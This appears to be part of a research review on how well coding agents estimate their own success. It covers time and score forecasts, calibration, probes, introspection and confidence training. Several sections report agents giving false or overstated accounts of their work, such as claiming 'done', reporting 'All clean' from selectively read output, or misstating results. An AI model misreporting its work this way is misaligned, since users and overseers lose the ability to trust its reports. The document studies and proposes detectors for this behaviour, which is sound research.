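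The Sonnet models in the earlier experiment became more confident as they worked, whereas these observers became less confident. Doing the work may encourage more optimism than watching it does, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

### Guessing the running time and the score

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents for two other estimates: how long a task would take them and how well they had done it. Their early studies used ProgramBench's program-rebuilding tasks.

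Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes per program on average and took 85. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. Claude's average was much closer because both models guessed roughly an hour and a half for most programs, and Claude happened to need about that long on average. On the programs Claude finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

Newer models also tend to overestimate how long tasks will take. On 222 tasks of many kinds, their forecasts were off from the actual running time by a typical factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, though the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual time.

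Models were much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, as long as they could see its record. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. It grew to 5.38 when the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, so the accurate estimates came largely from those clues.

The record of a ProgramBench run doesn't include the hidden test results, so an agent has to estimate its score without them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65.1% and 60.5% of the tests on average, and each overrated itself by about 20 percentage points. Their self-ratings had little correlation with their results on individual programs.

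A follow-up tested two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, estimating scores in the mid-90s for several runs that passed less than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Both models did worst on php-src, the source code of the programming language PHP. They judged that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

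Opus 5's tendency to underrate itself is weak evidence that it judges its own ability better. It passed 96.8% of the tests overall, so it had little room to overrate itself, and a habit of answering "about 85%" would produce similar results. The models were also asked in different ways. The older ones rated themselves at the end of the task, based on their own sense of effort, while the newer ones answered a separate question afterwards.

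### False claims of completion

Agents seldom state their confidence in their work as a percentage unless someone asks. They report that the job is done, and many developers rely on that report when deciding what to check.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports by coding agents in real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those contained more than one.

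The 37% includes reports with only minor errors. In one case from the same research, an agent created four to-do files but reported that the total had risen from six to 14. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted only severe cases of misrepresented success and found them in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. At that rate, someone who runs hundreds of sessions a year could expect several severe cases.

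Developers often notice when an agent misreports its own work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and 23% involved an inaccurate report of the agent's own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent overall, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. That share is higher for command-line agents, and its growth isn't statistically significant within either command-line or editor sessions alone, so some of it may come from the spread of command-line agents. Among episodes where the conversation showed the problem being resolved, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3%.

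Another way to measure false claims is to calculate what share of failed attempts the agent reported as successes. Advani (2026) did this in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* for eight model families doing simulated customer service. The agents claimed success in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, though the telecom tasks may also differ in other ways. Older models that wrote code to operate personal apps reported success in 76% of the failed runs where they gave an explicit verdict.

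An agent's admission of failure seems much more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the record of the work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### Three different faults

A false "done" can come from not checking the work, from checking it with weak tests, or from misreporting what a check found.

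In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. Running the code and checking for the tables would have revealed the problem. Agents also vouch for untested code when they change their work after testing it. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version differed from every version it had run.

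Agents sometimes check their work with tests too weak to support their conclusions. One agent repaired a plugin that hung when it started. The agent tested the plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to connect to, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung again on the next try.

The error rates used earlier for benchmark tests, r for rejected correct work and a for accepted wrong work, also show the effect of a weak test. If s is now the chance that the work is correct before the test, then

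$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{s(1-r)}{s(1-r)+(1-s)a}.$$

If s = 0.5 and r = 0.1, passing a test that accepts 24% of wrong work, about the rate estimated for SWE-bench Verified, raises the chance that the work is correct from 50% to 79%. Passing a weak test that accepts 70% of wrong work raises it only to 56%. An agent that treats either pass as proof will be overconfident, and far more so with the weak test.

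Misreporting is different because the agent already has the right information. One agent ran a code checker and kept only the output line showing that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. It reported "All clean", but that line can appear even when the checker finds errors, and a later run found one. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record showed one of them at 36 and 22.

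Misreported checks seem to be the least common of the three. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 6% misreported the outcome of a check, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often because the agent had left out part of the job or a condition it had promised to handle. Users may be less likely to notice misreported checks, so the true share could be higher. Anthropic's staff also saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exaggerate how complete its work was.

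People make similar misjudgements when they supervise agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) asked participants to rate their confidence in code they had produced with an agent's help. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed a hidden defect. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had missed it, averaging 5.8 minutes when they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes when they resolved it.

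### What running tests can add

Running a good test should improve both calibration and discrimination, because it adds information that reading the code may not provide. If the estimate depends only on whether the work passes a single test, its AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r-a).$$

This gives 0.83 for the better test in the example and 0.60 for the weak one. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who could only read the finished patches, scored between 0.51 and 0.58 without special instructions. The comparison is rough because agents can't see a benchmark's hidden tests and may write weaker ones themselves. The improvement in calibration also depends on the agent allowing for the test's errors.

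Work can pass its tests and still fail in ways they don't cover. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its changes to the wrong place, so they never reached the pull request the user wanted updated.

### A fresh reviewer

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same reply, 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.99 when it saw the patch in a new conversation as something the user had supplied.

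Most of the difference came from wrong patches, which received inflated ratings when they appeared to be the model's own earlier work. Judging a patch in a new conversation therefore improves discrimination between correct and wrong patches and reduces overrating, though the study didn't measure calibration directly because the ratings were not probabilities. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, and consistently increasing reasoning did not remove the bias. This bias differs from models' preference for their own output, which Epoch AI observed, because here the model judges the same patch each time.

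A new conversation removes one source of bias but doesn't make the model a good reviewer. Kaddour and colleagues' agents also started in new conversations, and they distinguished correct from incorrect work little better than chance. Their work was probably harder to judge because the tasks required changes to about four files on average, while Khullar and colleagues gave the models the relevant files and had them write each patch in one step.

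Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't reliably help. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points for all three models. It also reduced the share of failed patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to succeed, from 72% to 45%.

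In one task, a patch was supposed to add a new identifier to a book catalogue's search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later step would leave the identifier out. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered all the estimates about equally, by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed. The model got no better at telling the two apart, and a simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates gave much better calibration than the instruction did. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank their attempts but needs such a correction before it is read as a probability.

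The instruction may also have helped the other two models tell good patches from bad ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The gap between good and bad patches could be due to chance for both models (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The extra scrutiny raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Checking against a record

A reviewer can also compare a finished attempt with earlier ones whose results are known. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with four models and got AUROCs between 0.775 and 0.846 without extra training. A verifier trained for the purpose got between 0.595 and 0.806. Comparing attempts was clearly better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, but it requires earlier graded attempts, which a team starting on a new project won't have.

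When an agent misreports its work, the record of the attempt is the most useful evidence, but a model that only reads it may still be misled. Advani gave five models transcripts of customer-service tasks and asked whether the agent had succeeded. Even with the full task specification, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, because they took confident closing language as a sign of completion.

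Yang and colleagues got better results by having a model check each claim separately. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the record, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had already found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

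FaithDetector is therefore better at telling false claims from true ones, but it gives verdicts rather than probabilities, so its calibration is unknown. It can also be too strict. It flagged one claim, that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file. The installation had succeeded, and it normally creates that file.

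## Where a model's confidence comes from, and whether it can be improved

When a model estimates a 70% chance that it will fix a bug, the estimate could have three sources. The model may draw on its own internal state, such as whether it remembers the library involved. It may judge how hard the task looks, as any competent observer could. Or it may repeat claims about language models from its training text and copy how experts there talk about their work.

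All three could be partly true, but the difference matters to users. If a model only judges how difficult a task is, users gain nothing by asking the model that will do the work rather than another, and a simple statistical program might give better estimates.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

To separate the effect of a model's internal state from that of task difficulty, researchers can have the model and an outsider both predict the model's results. The outsider must get the same task descriptions and the same record of the model's past results. If the model's predictions are still more accurate, it has information that the outsider lacks.

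A good score from the model alone proves little, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted how new combinations of model and harness would do on SWE-bench Verified. Predictions based only on the share of other agents that had solved each task reached an AUROC of 0.852.

Researchers need a different test to tell whether a model is repeating training text. They can change what the model can do and check whether its predictions change too, because a phrase remembered from training would stay the same.

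### Reading a prediction from inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Without changing the model, researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for questions the model answers correctly and low for the others.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations after six open models had read a question but before they wrote any of the answer. They averaged the activations for correctly answered questions and for the rest, and took the difference w between the two averages. With μ as the midpoint between them, a new question with activations h gets

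$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1), so a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

The researchers fitted the probe on trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with an outside program that used only the question's text and was trained on the same trivia results. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

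| Questions | Probe | Outside program | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The outside program beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models. The probe did better on cities and arithmetic, so the activations seem to contain information about the model's knowledge that carries over to new subjects. No method worked well on the word problems, which take several steps to solve, possibly because a model does not yet have any internal sign of whether it will make a mistake halfway through.

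### Why stated confidence can miss what a probe finds

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia, while the model's stated confidence was no better than guessing. This is possible because a model writes a percentage the way it writes any other text. Its training may never have rewarded it for linking that percentage to the relevant activations, whereas the researchers fitted the probe to graded answers.

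A model's activations can also contain information about the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), a probe trained to find the correct option from a model's activations was right more often than the model was. Another probe could usually predict which option the model would choose.

A probe can also combine activations in a way the model never does, so its success doesn't prove that the model could report the same thing. Stated confidence also sometimes outperforms a probe. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

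### Probes on programming problems

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would solve a programming problem in at least one of five attempts. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 across six models and reasoning settings. But for the model with the highest AUROC, a program that based its predictions only on the words in the problem description reached 0.86, so most of the probe's predictive power was available without access to the model's internals.

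Probes may also be less useful for models that reason at length. On maths problems, a linear probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the reasoning setting went from low to high, while the model's success rate rose from 87% to 92%. A more flexible, non-linear probe reached 0.76 at the high setting.

Activations seem to represent human difficulty more clearly than the model's chances of success. In maths contests, probe predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard students found the problems, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 with human difficulty on Codeforces problems. Still, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's results better than human difficulty did, so the activations contained some information specific to the model.

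### Is any of this information private?

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used another language model as the outsider. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe used that model's own activations, and the others used the activations of similar models reading the same question.

Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. The models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of the questions, so signs that one would succeed usually applied to the other. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage on factual questions but not on maths.

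The advantage was small. In a version with a larger fourth model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the original three. The comparison may even exaggerate the advantage, because when one model succeeds on a question and the other fails, any sign of the outsider's own success is misleading about the other model. The study didn't cover programming, which needs both reasoning and remembered facts about libraries.

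In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained whole models to make the predictions and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness. Llama3-70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting Llama's results. When both models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

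Access to past results helped a predictor more than being the model it was predicting. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the results of eight models, including its own. On turning questions into database queries, a task close to programming, it predicted one model's results with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for a predictor trained only on that model's results. The small model also predicted well for new models but less well for new kinds of question, although results from 5% of a new dataset were enough to correct its calibration.

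### Can models predict their own behaviour?

The strongest evidence that models have private information about themselves comes from a simpler task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples. Llama 70B then predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it.

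Further training, which included no questions about the model itself, then changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This is hard to explain if the model was only repeating statements from its training text.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does merely because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. Testing each pair in both directions rules out one model being the better predictor overall, but behaviour like its own could still be easier for a model to learn. The paper also points out that Binder and colleagues' models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection.

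In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard for introspection. They accept that a model might predict its answer by privately working it out, but argue that introspection also requires the model to represent its internal states as internal states. They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their activations, and found that simple programs with access only to the input did as well. In another test, models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations when only the prompt was unusual.

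*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues for the more positive view. It reports that leading models, without special training, have privileged access to how they will behave, but that doing well on one task that tests this doesn't readily carry over to others.

A model doesn't need to meet the stricter standard to predict its own success. Working out the answer privately would be enough, but this seems to work only for short answers. The models Binder and colleagues tested could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of their own response. A patch that takes dozens of tool calls is much harder to work out in advance.

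### Using confidence without stating it

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested models with two games. In one, a model could answer a question or pass it to a simulated teammate. A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong should pass those questions to the teammate. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as question length, the correlation between these decisions and the model's earlier results was at most 0.3 across 17 models.

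The second game tested whether models know what they would say. The researcher told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that other strategies, such as guessing at random, couldn't explain.

An earlier report on the same research, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that models used outward signs of difficulty even when these didn't predict their own results. It calls this a tendency to "play a part", which fits the idea that some of their confidence comes from training text.

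### Are weaker programmers more overconfident?

In psychology, the Dunning-Kruger effect is a tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested for it in six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, a model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it repeatedly chose which of two questions it was more confident about answering, and a chess-style rating system turned these choices into scores.

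The weaker models, Mistral and Phi-3, were more overconfident than GPT-4o. The models were also more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python and JavaScript.

This pattern needs no special psychological explanation. Let A be a model's accuracy in a language and C its average confidence. Overconfidence is C − A, so accuracy appears on both sides of the comparison:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(C-A,\,A)=\mathrm{Cov}(C,A)-\mathrm{Var}(A).$$

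The result is negative whenever confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each point of accuracy. A model that always reported 80% confidence would be 40 points overconfident when its accuracy was 40% and 10 points underconfident when it was 90%. It would show a perfect Dunning-Kruger pattern without assessing its own ability.

Chance errors in measuring accuracy create the same pattern, since a model looks both weaker and more overconfident in a language that happens to have unusually hard questions. This effect should be small here because most languages had about 1,000 questions. The study does not establish whether the pattern is purely statistical.

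The study's reported correlations are less trustworthy than its charts. They compare accuracy with absolute minus relative confidence, which doesn't measure overconfidence, and the study reports that this difference is larger where models perform better. It also reports identical correlations and p-values for its analysis across 37 languages and its analysis across six models. One of those p-values is about 0.00000002, but an exact test of rank correlation with six models can't produce a p-value below about 0.003.

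The charts still give users reason to discount a model's confidence more when they work in a rare programming language, because that confidence changes too little from one language to another.

### An outside predictor for coding agents

Ge and colleagues built a predictor for coding agents based on item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty separately. The predictor estimates an agent's ability from its results on other tasks, and a new task's difficulty from the task description, the repository's state, the tests and the reference solution. A language model rates these materials on features such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs, and another model turns their text into numbers.

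On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 for a baseline that assumed each agent would succeed at its usual rate on every task. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 0.763 and 0.656. Predictions were worse for a new benchmark, with a best AUROC of 0.696 when SWE-Bench Pro was left out of the training data.

These figures are higher than the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found when models judged their own chances on SWE-Bench Pro, but the comparison isn't fair. The outside predictor was given the solution and the tests, which nobody has when a user reports a new bug. With only the task description, its AUROC on SWE-Bench Pro was about 0.72. It also ranked attempts by many agents together, so part of its score came from predicting that strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, which can't help a model that judges only its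 own attempts.

No published study of coding agents seems to have fairly compared a model's predictions of its own success with an outside predictor's. A fair comparison would give the model and the predictor the same task description, repository and record of the model's past results, and compute the AUROC for that model alone.

### Training a model to give better estimates

Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers, which can make the models more overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B this way on maths. Its average confidence on a set of contest problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got most of them wrong.

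One remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. If a model has a chance p of being right and states a confidence c, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2,$$

which is lowest when c = p. With a 30% chance of success, a model that answers 30% expects a penalty of 0.21, while one that answers 90% expects 0.57. An earlier method called RLCR uses this penalty.

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single combined reward for correct code and accurate confidence makes the two goals interfere. In their method, DCPO, the model writes a solution and then its confidence in it. The reward for correct code affects only how the model writes the solution, and a separate reward affects only the confidence. The target for the confidence combines the result of that attempt with the success rate across eight attempts at the same problem.

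The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one collection of programming problems and tested it on others. The table shows results for LiveCodeBench version 5. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Problems solved | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22.8% | 0.482 | 0.634 |
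| Reward for correct code only | 32.0% | 0.393 | 0.693 |
| Combined reward (RLCR) | 26.7% | 0.231 | 0.785 |
| Separate rewards (DCPO) | 31.4% | 0.223 | 0.796 |

DCPO kept nearly all of the improvement in coding and made the model's confidence more accurate, though a calibration error of 22 points is still large. The AUROC also rose, so the model must have learned to use information that its earlier confidence had missed. This could be information about the problem that an outsider could use just as well.

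### Whether the improvement carries over

Ma and colleagues tested the model on new problems, but these were the same kind of short, self-contained exercises as the training problems. The model also gave its confidence after writing a solution, so the results provide little evidence about estimates made before attempting a problem.

Evidence from other subjects is mixed. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that this kind of training consistently improved confidence estimates on unfamiliar subjects, even where it didn't significantly improve accuracy. But the benefit depended on the training questions. Training on general-knowledge questions that require several steps improved confidence estimates on medical cases, but training on medical cases didn't help with the general questions. Kadavath and colleagues also got much better estimates for Python problems once they included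 such problems in the training.

The confidence levels a model already tends to give can also limit what it learns. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reward-based training can reinforce only the answers a model produces. A model that almost always gives 99% will rarely give 30%, so it has little chance to learn when 30% would earn a better reward. The paper proposes first training the model on examples with a wide range of well-calibrated confidence levels.

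None of these studies trained confidence on long tasks in real repositories. That training would take a lot of compute, since DCPO needs eight attempts per problem, and it would also pass on the grader's mistakes. For example, if half of a model's patches are correct, and the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 24% of wrong ones, about 57% of its patches will pass. Perfect training would then teach the model to report 57% confidence when its chance of being correct is 50%.
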